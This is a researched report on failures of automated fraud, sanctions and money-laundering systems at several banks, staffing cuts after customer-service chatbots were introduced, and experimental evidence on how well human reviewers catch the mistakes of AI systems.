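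The OCC ended its order in June 2026, as Hill reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026). The CFPB's order runs until July 2027 unless the agency ends it early. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* page showed no termination in June 2026, but that is weak evidence that the order was still in force, because the agency's Wells Fargo page doesn't mention that Wells Fargo's order has ended.

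The Californians' lawsuit is still going on. In August 2026, the court rejected most of the bank's attempt to have the case decided without a trial, according to Berg's *BofA Loses Bid To Exit COVID-Era Calif. Benefits Card MDL* (2026). In *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon quote the judge as finding "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression. That question can go to trial, and no court has yet decided it.

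The bank argues that it has already fully repaid all the customers in the case, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. It also argues that the group suing it includes criminals because nobody can reliably tell them apart from honest cardholders, which would mean that the filter couldn't either.

U.S. Bank responded similarly to the same surge, freezing benefit cards in the summer of 2020 and making customers verify their identities to regain access. Banking Dive reports that in December 2023 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $20.7 million. The bank defended the freezes as a measure against fraud, introduced after the benefits it had to distribute increased 40-fold.

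The CFPB ended that order in September 2025, years ahead of schedule. According to Orrick's *CFPB terminates four consent orders against national banks, one against lender* (2025), the agency's reason was that the bank had paid its penalty, compensated customers and taken steps to prevent further violations. The agency didn't say its original findings were wrong.

### Wells Fargo's frozen accounts

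From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to find accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque. The bank then typically froze the whole account, along with any others the customer had, which did more harm than necessary.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with Wells Fargo, from December, covers more than one million customers. They couldn't access their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed their accounts and returned it. Wells Fargo also neither admitted nor denied the findings.

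The bank agreed to pay these customers more than $160 million, or roughly $160 each. The whole settlement was $3.7 billion, but most of that concerned car loans, mortgages and other matters, so it doesn't measure the harm the freezes caused.

Software may not have made these decisions alone. In its press release, the CFPB blames "a faulty automated filter's determination", but the order describes a system that identified accounts "for employee review" and a bank that based its suspicions "largely" on that system. Employees therefore had at least a formal role. The CFPB doesn't say what they checked or how often they disagreed with the system, so it is unclear whether they made real decisions or just approved what the system flagged.

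Either way, the bank could have harmed customers much less, even with the same false alarms. Suppose a customer has $2,500 of wages in an account and pays in a $400 cheque, which the system wrongly flags. If the bank holds the cheque, the customer waits for $400. If it freezes all the customer's accounts, the customer loses access to $2,900 and any savings, and may miss a rent payment. If the only risk is that the cheque is forged, holding it protects the bank as well as a freeze does.

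The order required Wells Fargo to hold only the deposit in question, or use another limited restraint, when this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block an entire account when it had good reason, such as when the customer seemed to be a criminal. It had already changed its practice by the time of the order. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January that the order had ended.

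### Starling's incomplete sanctions list

When screening misses someone it should have caught, the failure can last for years because nobody complains about it, as a customer who can't buy food usually would.

British banks must not provide services to people under financial sanctions, so they use software to compare their customers' names with an official list. In January 2023, the app-based bank Starling discovered that its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of that list since 2017. In that time, the bank had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. The FCA described the failure in a September 2024 notice and fined Starling almost £29 million.

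If a screening system loads only part of a sanctions list, better name-matching can't find the customers whose names are missing. Suppose the full list has 3,000 names and the system has loaded 300. Even perfect matching will find only 10% of the bank's sanctioned customers, assuming they are spread evenly over the list. Investigators who look only at alerts will notice nothing wrong, because some alerts will be real matches and most will be false, as they would be with a complete list.

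Missing names in a sanctions screening system are much easier to test for than a weak fraud model. Sanctions lists are public, whereas banks often wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. An employee could have entered 50 names from the official list as dummy customers and counted the alerts. With only a tenth of the list loaded, about 45 of the 50 would have triggered no alert.

After the discovery, an internal review found wider problems with Starling's sanctions controls, and the bank reported several possible breaches to the authorities. The FCA called the controls "shockingly lax".

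The fine also covered a broken agreement that had little to do with name-matching. In 2021, the FCA was worried about Starling's defences against financial crime, and the bank agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until it improved those defences. It then opened more than 54,000 such accounts by November 2023.

### What TD Bank chose not to monitor

Starling didn't know about the gap in its screening. TD Bank's American business created a much larger one on purpose.

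Banks monitor transactions for signs of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits that don't fit a customer's business. Much of this monitoring uses rules, called "scenarios", that describe suspicious patterns. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the US Department of Justice reported that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank had excluded all domestic transfers through the main US clearing system for electronic payments, most cheques and many other types of transaction.

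If laundered money had been spread evenly over all transactions, the bank could have detected at most 8% of it, however good its detection scenarios were. The true limit was probably higher, because launderers use some types of payment more than others. The bank also added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022.

The Justice Department traced much of this to a budget rule that the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". Executives did not allow budgets to rise from year to year, even as profits and risks grew. Employees knew about gaps in the monitoring, but the bank did not fix them.

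Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them relied on large cash deposits and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing them. Branch staff handled these deposits, so the bank could have discovered them without software. The bank had also told some branches to stop filing internal reports about certain suspicious customers, which removed a human check that might have made up for the missing automated one.

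TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. By pleading guilty, the bank admitted the facts of its case, which Bank of America and Wells Fargo did not do in their settlements.

More recent American cases reveal less about the software. Bank of America acknowledged problems with its transaction monitoring, governance and training before the OCC ordered it to improve its anti-money-laundering controls, according to American Banker. The bank that froze too many benefit cards apparently also had trouble finding suspicious payments. The OCC (2026) issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in May for weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering programme, and a similar one against United Texas Bank in July. Its announcements describe the weaknesses only in general terms, so they aren't evidence that software failed at either bank.

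### Software faults and management decisions

One way to separate the two is to ask how much better software would have helped if managers had made all the same decisions.

| Bank | What better software would have changed | What managers could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Fewer honest customers denied | Checked a sample of denials, left old refunds alone, verified customers itself |
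| Wells Fargo | Fewer false alarms | Held the suspicious deposit and left the other money available |
| Starling | Little, unless it also had the full list | Tested the system with names from the official list |
| TD Bank | Little, since most transactions never reached it | Paid to monitor more types of transaction |

A better filter would have helped Bank of America most. If it had used the customer's location and past spending, it might have separated many robbed customers from criminals. But it would still have made mistakes, and each Californian whose account was wrongly frozen would still have had to phone a department that hardly ever answered. The CFPB's word "faulty" can mislead because, as far as the public record shows, the filter applied its three indicators as the bank had designed them. The freezes that failed to take effect in the autumn of 2020 were closer to a technical fault,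 and that fault benefited customers.

Growth or a sudden rise in volume put pressure on most of these banks. Bank of America and U.S. Bank had a few months to deal with a surge nobody had planned for. Starling's customer numbers rose more than 80-fold over about six years, which gave it far more time to adapt. TD Bank's refusal to spend more was as much a problem as its growth. The CFPB doesn't describe any surge at Wells Fargo, where freezing entire accounts seems to have been routine.

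None of the banks seems to have had a reliable way to find out whether its system was right, partly because wrongful freezes and missed cases need different checks. A bank can find wrongful freezes by listening to the affected customers, provided they can reach someone who can reverse the decision. To find missed cases, it has to look at customers and payments that never raised an alert, or listen to branch staff who have noticed something odd.

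Complaints helped expose Bank of America's filter, which a court stopped after a little over eight months. Starling's gap lasted more than five years and TD's more than six. But complaints don't always work quickly. Wells Fargo kept freezing whole accounts for more than five years, although every affected customer had a reason to complain.

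## What happens when a bank cuts the staff behind the automation?

Banks often cut staff after automating part of their customer service, and some then find they still need those people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed one such cut within weeks. Klarna started recruiting human agents again, but kept its chatbot and used it for more work. Other banks announced much larger cuts in 2026 and have not reversed them. A bank that cuts too far may have nobody to take over when a system fails or demand jumps. The public evidence for this is thin, and parts of the argument are conjecture.

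### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

By July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, was using an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank wanted to automate simple requests and leave staff more time for difficult ones. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that CBA declared 45 customer service roles redundant at the end of July, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) puts the total planned cuts at 90 roles, including these 45.

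The Finance Sector Union disputed that calls had fallen. Its members said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. According to the union's *WIN*, the bank kept refusing to disclose its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

About three weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank withdrew them. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says managers conceded that they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would last for months.

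CBA never published its weekly call volumes, how it measured the drop of 2,000 calls, or how it got from that figure to 45 roles. The union didn't publish a count either, and relied on its members' accounts.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose 100,000 customers would have rung in a week without the bot, and 98,000 rang with it. The bot saved 2,000 calls, but if only 95,000 customers rang in a typical week a few months earlier, staff were still busier than before. Before cutting jobs, a bank has to know how many calls it will get, as well as how many the bot has saved.

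### How many people do 2,000 calls keep busy?

Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that alone probably wouldn't free 45 people. If a call takes eight minutes and each employee spends 30 hours a week on calls, 2,000 calls would occupy about nine employees. The call length and weekly hours are guesses, because CBA published neither.

2,000 calls × 8 minutes ≈ 267 hours a week

267 hours ÷ 30 hours per person ≈ 9 people

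On these assumptions, the bot would have freed 45 people only if it had saved about 10,000 calls a week, or if the 2,000 calls had lasted 40 minutes each.

The estimate leaves out the time spent writing up calls, and two extra minutes per call would raise it to 11 people. But a bot that handles simple requests probably saves mostly short calls, and if those last four minutes, the estimate falls below five. Some of the 45 roles may also have been part-time. The timing of the saved calls matters too, because a bank needs enough staff for Monday morning even if Wednesday afternoon has become quiet.

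The largest omission from this arithmetic favours the bank, because a bot that sorts calls can also shorten the ones that still reach a person, for instance by finding out the reason for the call first. Information Age puts CBA's contact centre staff at 2,400. If all of them took calls for 30 hours a week, they would handle about 540,000 calls a week, and saving seven seconds on each would free the other 36 people. The arithmetic therefore shows that the reason the bank gave wasn't enough by itself, but it doesn't prove that the bot could not have replaced 45 roles.

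At that volume, 2,000 calls would be less than 0.4% of the total, which normal weekly variation could easily hide. The bank could have measured the effect by sending a random share of callers straight to staff for a few weeks and comparing the two groups.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans. In February 2024, it announced that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. It also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers now finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

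The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence than a containment rate would be. But the assistant handled the easiest questions, such as whether a payment had arrived, which may explain some of the difference in time.

The figure of 700 is possible, depending on how the agents work. It implies that each human agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes. If a conversation with a person lasted 11 minutes, each agent would have been handling nearly four at once. Chat agents do handle several customers at a time, and some of the conversations may have been very short.

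In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a recruitment drive to ensure that customers could always reach a person. The drive began with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first".

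A week later, Siemiatkowski said reports of a retreat were wrong. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, which Klarna equated with the work of about 800 people. It had also taken on harder tasks, such as telling customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations with the work of 700 people in 2024, but 1.3 million errands with the work of 800 in 2025. Perhaps an errand can take several conversations, or the work had become harder. Unless Klarna explains how it converts conversations into staff numbers, outsiders can't tell how much the assistant's workload grew.

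By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was claiming that Klarna's assistant did the work of more than 850 people and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). He repeated the figure of about 850 in Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), an interview published by July. When the interviewer suggested that Klarna had backtracked, he called that "incorrect". He said nobody had lost their job to the assistant, because the agents it replaced worked for outsourcing companies, which moved them to other clients. He also said that customers who think a decision is unfair should be entitled to speak to a person.

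Klarna now recruits some of its customers as freelance agents. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski told the "20VC" podcast that satisfaction with them was "through the roof", but he gave no score. Klarna's own workforce keeps shrinking. Kantrowitz reports 5,527 employees in December 2022 and 3,422 two years later, and the company had about 2,700 by the time of the Semafor interview. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports a target of under 2,000.

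Klarna never gave its AI assistant less work, although people often cite the company as proof that AI customer service failed. The better lesson is about staffing, because Klarna concluded that it needed a different kind of human agent for the remaining conversations and had to pay more for them. It could change course fairly cheaply because it had ended work with outsourcing companies rather than dismissed a large team of its own.

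### Cuts that banks have kept

In October 2026, Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, by the end of the year. ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026) reports that 1,000 had already gone. Around 60% of the cuts are in support functions, including software developers. The bank's chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", and International Business Times UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026) notes that the bank doesn't attribute every lost job to AI. The union Unite called the cuts a "short-term, kneejerk approach".

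Barclays also said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year. That is a much larger fall than CBA's would have been on the assumptions above. But the fall may include customers who gave up in the app and didn't ring, and Barclays didn't say how many call-centre jobs it was cutting as a result.

NatWest cut about 1,000 full-time jobs in the three months to September and 1,400 in the year to September, according to BriefTea's *NatWest Cuts 1,000 More Jobs in AI Efficiency Drive*, a short summary of a report in The Independent. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 7,000 corporate-function jobs by 2030. National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 jobs, most of them before Christmas, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026).

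CBA has made further cuts since its apology. By the union's count, it cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026, many of them in technology rather than call centres. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved into other roles, as Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* reports.

AI's part in these cuts is unclear. When CBA cut about 120 roles in April, the union said automation had affected six of them, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. In July, the union accused the bank of moving technology work to India, where the bank's staff had grown from about 3,000 in 2022 to 7,000 by mid-2025. The bank denied this and has also denied that its technology cuts result directly from AI, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech jobs*. A bank may prefer to credit AI when speaking to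 investors but play it down to staff.

Cuts to technology teams can increase over-reliance as much as cuts to call centres, because a bank needs engineers to find and repair a faulty system. The reports on these cuts don't give separate figures for fraud investigators, so they don't show whether the banks now have fewer people to check alerts.

### How a bank becomes dependent

A bank can come to depend on automation without making any single bad decision. The dependence starts when bots handle the simple cases and leave the hard ones to staff, which CBA and Klarna both describe as the purpose of their bots. This split also makes call counts a poor guide to how many staff the bank needs.

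Take 1,000 calls, of which 600 are simple and last four minutes each, while 400 are hard and last 14. The average is eight minutes. A bot then takes over 500 of the simple calls:

| | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to staff | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average length | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total work | 133 hours | 100 hours |

The number of calls has fallen by half, but the work has fallen by only a quarter because the remaining calls are longer, and most are harder. If a manager halved the team, each remaining employee would have 50% more work.

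New employees may lose the cases they used to learn from. Handling hundreds of ordinary card disputes teaches someone what a normal one looks like, which helps them spot a strange one. If the bot takes all the ordinary disputes, recruits have to start with the strange ones. This is plausible, but it is conjecture for these banks because none has published a comparison of staff who trained before and after automation. A bank could avoid the problem by training recruits on old cases or by deliberately sending some simple ones to people.

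Banks can also lose experienced staff. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at CBA for 25 years, helped test the chatbot's replies before the bank made her redundant. She chose not to return after the bank reversed the cuts, so it lost someone who knew both the work and the chatbot's answers. ITPro cites research on UK technology leaders in general, in which 55% of those who had cut staff for AI admitted they had acted too hastily and now faced talent shortages. Their opinions don't measure how much skill their companies lost.

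A bank can lose skill without dismissing anyone. Siemiatkowski says that about 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year and that the company relies on this to shrink. If a fraud team of 100 people lost 20% a year and hired no replacements, about 33 would remain after five years.

Banks tend to cut spare capacity next, because on a normal day it looks like waste. For example, a call centre might have 100 people on shift and enough work for 90. If a bot takes over a tenth of the work, 81 people can handle the rest. If the bank then cuts the team to 85, it has four spare people instead of ten.

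| Situation | People needed | Shortage in a team of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 81 | None |
| Demand rises by 10% | 89 | 4 |
| Bot stops working | 90 | 5 |
| Both at once | 99 | 14 |

The old team of 100 could have coped with all four situations. When the new team is 14 people short, 14 hours of work pile up every hour, or about 105 eight-minute calls. The two problems can easily coincide, since a computer failure that stops the bot may also stop payments and make customers call.

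CBA provides the most direct evidence for this step. If the union's account is right, the bank was paying overtime and putting team leaders on the phones while it was declaring 45 people surplus. Bank of America's surge in benefit-card claims shows what a much larger jump in demand can do, although its shortage of investigators didn't come from earlier job cuts. The evidence on outages is weaker. Klarna's assistant handled two thirds of the company's chats in 2025, so an outage would have left human agents with three times as many chats as usual, but nobody has reported one there.

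Keeping idle staff all year is expensive, so a bank might reasonably train people in other departments to answer calls in an emergency. It might also pay an outsourcing company to keep people available, but this works only if other banks don't need the same people on the same day.

Automated systems at several banks might fail at the same time if the banks rely on one supplier. OpenAI provides the technology behind Klarna's assistant, and both CBA and NatWest have agreements with it. CBA's agreement covers scam and fraud prevention and personalised services, so the three banks don't necessarily use OpenAI's models for the same work. They may also have alternatives ready. The banks share a supplier, but it is conjecture that their systems would all fail together. If they did, the banks would all need extra staff at once, and the outsourced agents who moved from Klarna to other clients would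 already be busy.

### Taking a chatbot out of service

A bank can withdraw a chatbot that has a serious fault, as long as people can take the work back. Such withdrawals may be common. Sinch, which sells communications technology, surveyed more than 500 leaders of financial businesses in January 2026. It found that 61% of their organisations had deployed AI communications agents, and that 69% of those had withdrawn one at least once. *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot*, Sinch's article carried by the broadcaster KESQ, lists exposure of customer data (27%) and invented answers (21%) as the leading causes.

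The 69% is a vendor's finding, and the article describes it in one place as a share of organisations and in another as a share of AI agents. If ten banks each ran ten agents and withdrew one, all of the banks would have withdrawn an agent, but only 10% of the agents would have been withdrawn. If the figure refers to organisations, it comes to about 42% of everyone surveyed. Sinch also concludes that communications infrastructure predicts success better than anything else it studied, but it sells such infrastructure and so has an interest in that conclusion.

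The withdrawal rate was higher still among the organisations with the most controls. Sinch suggests that a low rate may mean poor monitoring, which is plausible because a bank can't withdraw a chatbot over a fault it hasn't noticed. The article doesn't say how long the withdrawals lasted or who answered customers in the meantime. A bank could test how well its own staff would cope by switching off its chatbot for an hour, first on a quiet day and then on a busy one, and measuring how long customers wait.

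## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they miss many others and add a few of their own, so keeping them doesn't guarantee effective oversight. In the experiments closest to banking, professional fraud analysts missed more than half of the fraudulent payments they reviewed, whether or not they saw a fraud score. People do better when they have information the system lacks, have time to use it and later learn whether they were right.

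### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Two experiments used the same three professional analysts, who reviewed payments to a large online retailer. Both involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The retailer's model approved 82% of payments automatically and declined about 3%, so the analysts mostly saw the uncertain cases.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that first showed the analysts only the details of each payment, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate for such payments,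 15%. It used 500 payments in each condition and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Recall, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 82% | 49% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 81–83% | 38–41% |

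The score made the analysts less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. The second team thinks the artificial fraud rate may explain the difference, since analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will do badly when half are fraudulent. In the first experiment, the analysts approved about three quarters of the payments.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' performance, as it is for the fraud models. Because 15% of the payments were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. In 2022, the score reduced the share of honest payments that analysts wrongly declined from 19% to 12%, but they caught no more fraud.

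Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes cost the retailer. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the payment's value and that a wrongful block costs 0.8 times the payment's value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. On these assumptions, the analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both results were better than approving every payment, which would have lost about 13% if fraudulent and honest payments were equally large on average, or blocking every payment, which would have lost 20%.

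The score cut the average decision from 79 to 51 seconds, counting each escalation as ten minutes. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, as analysts sent only 2.2% of payments for a second opinion with the score, compared with 5.9% without it. The rest came from analysts working slightly faster.

Neither experiment included the model deciding alone, so they don't show whether the analysts improved on it.

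### Explanations that raise confidence

The explanations listed the six features that had most raised or lowered the score, marked in red or green. Such explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, because a reviewer who can see the reasons for a score should be able to tell when the score is wrong.

In the 2022 experiment, explanations didn't help. Analysts took 58 to 67 seconds per decision, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 51 seconds with the score alone. Recall, the share of frauds they caught, was about ten percentage points lower, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance. Yet analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone and 12% with only the payment details.

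The researchers also tried fake explanations, built on irrelevant features such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts noticed that these were poor and reported less confidence, but performed about as well as with the real ones. By then they may have learned to ignore the explanations, as one analyst described doing whenever they made no sense.

Many studies of explanations measure only what users think of them. For example, *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) asked 24 anti-money-laundering professionals to rate two kinds of explanation on qualities such as trust and clarity. The professionals clearly preferred the kind that traced a path between accounts, but their ratings don't show that it would improve their decisions.

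*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports a month-long live trial in which three analysts received alerts with explanations written by an LLM. The share of alerts that proved worth investigating rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and the analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort. But the analysts' own conclusions probably determined which alerts counted as worthwhile. If so, persuasive explanations could have raised the figure without the model being any better.

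Explanations may work better when they contain something the reviewer can check. An investigator can verify "this invoice names an account opened last week" far more easily than "account age raised the score". *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested a system that looks for companies exaggerating their use of AI. Fourteen analysts from securities regulators took part. Those who received reports with evidence on each claim detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43% faster, with no significant increase in false alarms. However, the comparison group had only its usual tools, so the gain may have come from the system's verdicts rather than the evidence.

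### Bankers and a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose between pairs of loan applicants. These applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum, seen it tripled, and decided how much to send back. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

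One group decided without AI advice. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two advised groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the two systems' advice equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system they had. The researchers therefore concluded that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm, not automation bias.

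The biased advice still affected participants' decisions. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. If advice raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 55%, few people will notice its influence on their own decisions, but it will change about 500 out of 10,000 decisions. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

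Human reviewers may not notice that a bank's fraud model flags honest older customers more often than honest younger ones, because each reviewer sees individual cases and the unfairness shows only in the totals.

### When the pair does worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to look for general patterns. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

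Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, a small effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* divides the difference in average performance by the typical spread of the results, so that studies with different measures can be compared.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

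One of the experiments shows the pattern well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The AI got 27 out of every 100 birds wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those to reach 90% accuracy. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. They might, for example, have corrected nine and introduced thirteen.

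The balance can be written as a formula. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its correct decisions. The reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*

If the system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the share of mistakes they correct is more than nine times the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. This is hard, and it gets harder as the system improves.

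Human review is much more useful for fraud alerts, because most of them are wrong. In the earlier example of a million payments, only 400 of the 5,398 alerts were real. Suppose investigators release 80% of the false alarms and 30% of the frauds. They spare about 4,000 honest customers and let 120 frauds through. At £20 for a wrongful block and £400 for a missed fraud, they save £80,000 and lose £48,000, before counting their wages, so they would be useful despite making many mistakes. However, they could not catch the 100 frauds that never raised an alert.

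The meta-analysis has limits. Its results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks studied may not reflect how companies use AI. It also covers studies only up to mid-2023, so it misses most research on LLMs.

### Checking what an LLM wrote

In newer studies, people check the work of LLMs, and the results are not much better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people chose between two possible answers after consulting an LLM that had its own guess. There was no evidence that they were more accurate than the LLM alone. In the version without prepared arguments, they were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the LLM.

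Another group saw arguments for both answers and was more accurate when the LLM's guess was wrong. A bank could similarly show an investigator the best arguments that a payment is legitimate alongside the best arguments that it is fraudulent.

Agents are harder to check because they take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people looked for errors in an agent's record of its actions. They missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Explanations had also made the fraud analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

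In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. People who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found the evidence but misread it. The bank agent that skips a required notice and files a perfect-looking dispute makes this hidden kind of mistake.

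Access to an LLM can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. When nothing depended on their accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat. For an investigator, "I don't know" is often the right answer, because it leads to a phone call or an escalation.

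LLMs look more useful for drafting. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators at a financial technology company assessed AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports, which financial firms send to the authorities. They rated the drafts about 70% complete and estimated a 61% time saving. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people and AI did better together at creating content than at making decisions. But the investigators knew they were there to judge the drafts. In routine work, reviewers have to notice the missing 30%, which is harder than correcting a false sentence.

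### Why reviewers go wrong

The most direct evidence of anchoring, in which people start from a suggestion and adjust too little, comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

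People may also defer more when a suggestion is difficult to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A fraud investigator who can't reach the customer has difficulty checking the system's suggestion.

The fraud experiments offer weaker support for anchoring. If all three analysts had relied on the score, they should have agreed more often once they saw it. In the 2021 experiment, their average agreement fell from 77% to 63%, though this was measured on a small set of shared payments. They seem to have used the score in different ways.

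People also miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare, appearing in about 10% of items or fewer. Researchers have found this effect in airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. Only 7.4% of the alerts in the example were real frauds, so investigators could get used to closing alerts and close one that was a real fraud.

A newer experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the opposite. The paper studied learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. It first showed that such systems can pass on a very skewed selection. With chest X-rays, three methods sent people about 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

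They then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly. That share rose to 72% when half the pictures were smooth, and to 79% when only 10% were. People were worse at recognising whichever type was common. The researchers tentatively suggest that after a long run of identical answers, people feel that the run must end, as students do when the answer to five questions in a row is "B". Consistent with this, when participants switched answers, they were more often wrong after longer runs.

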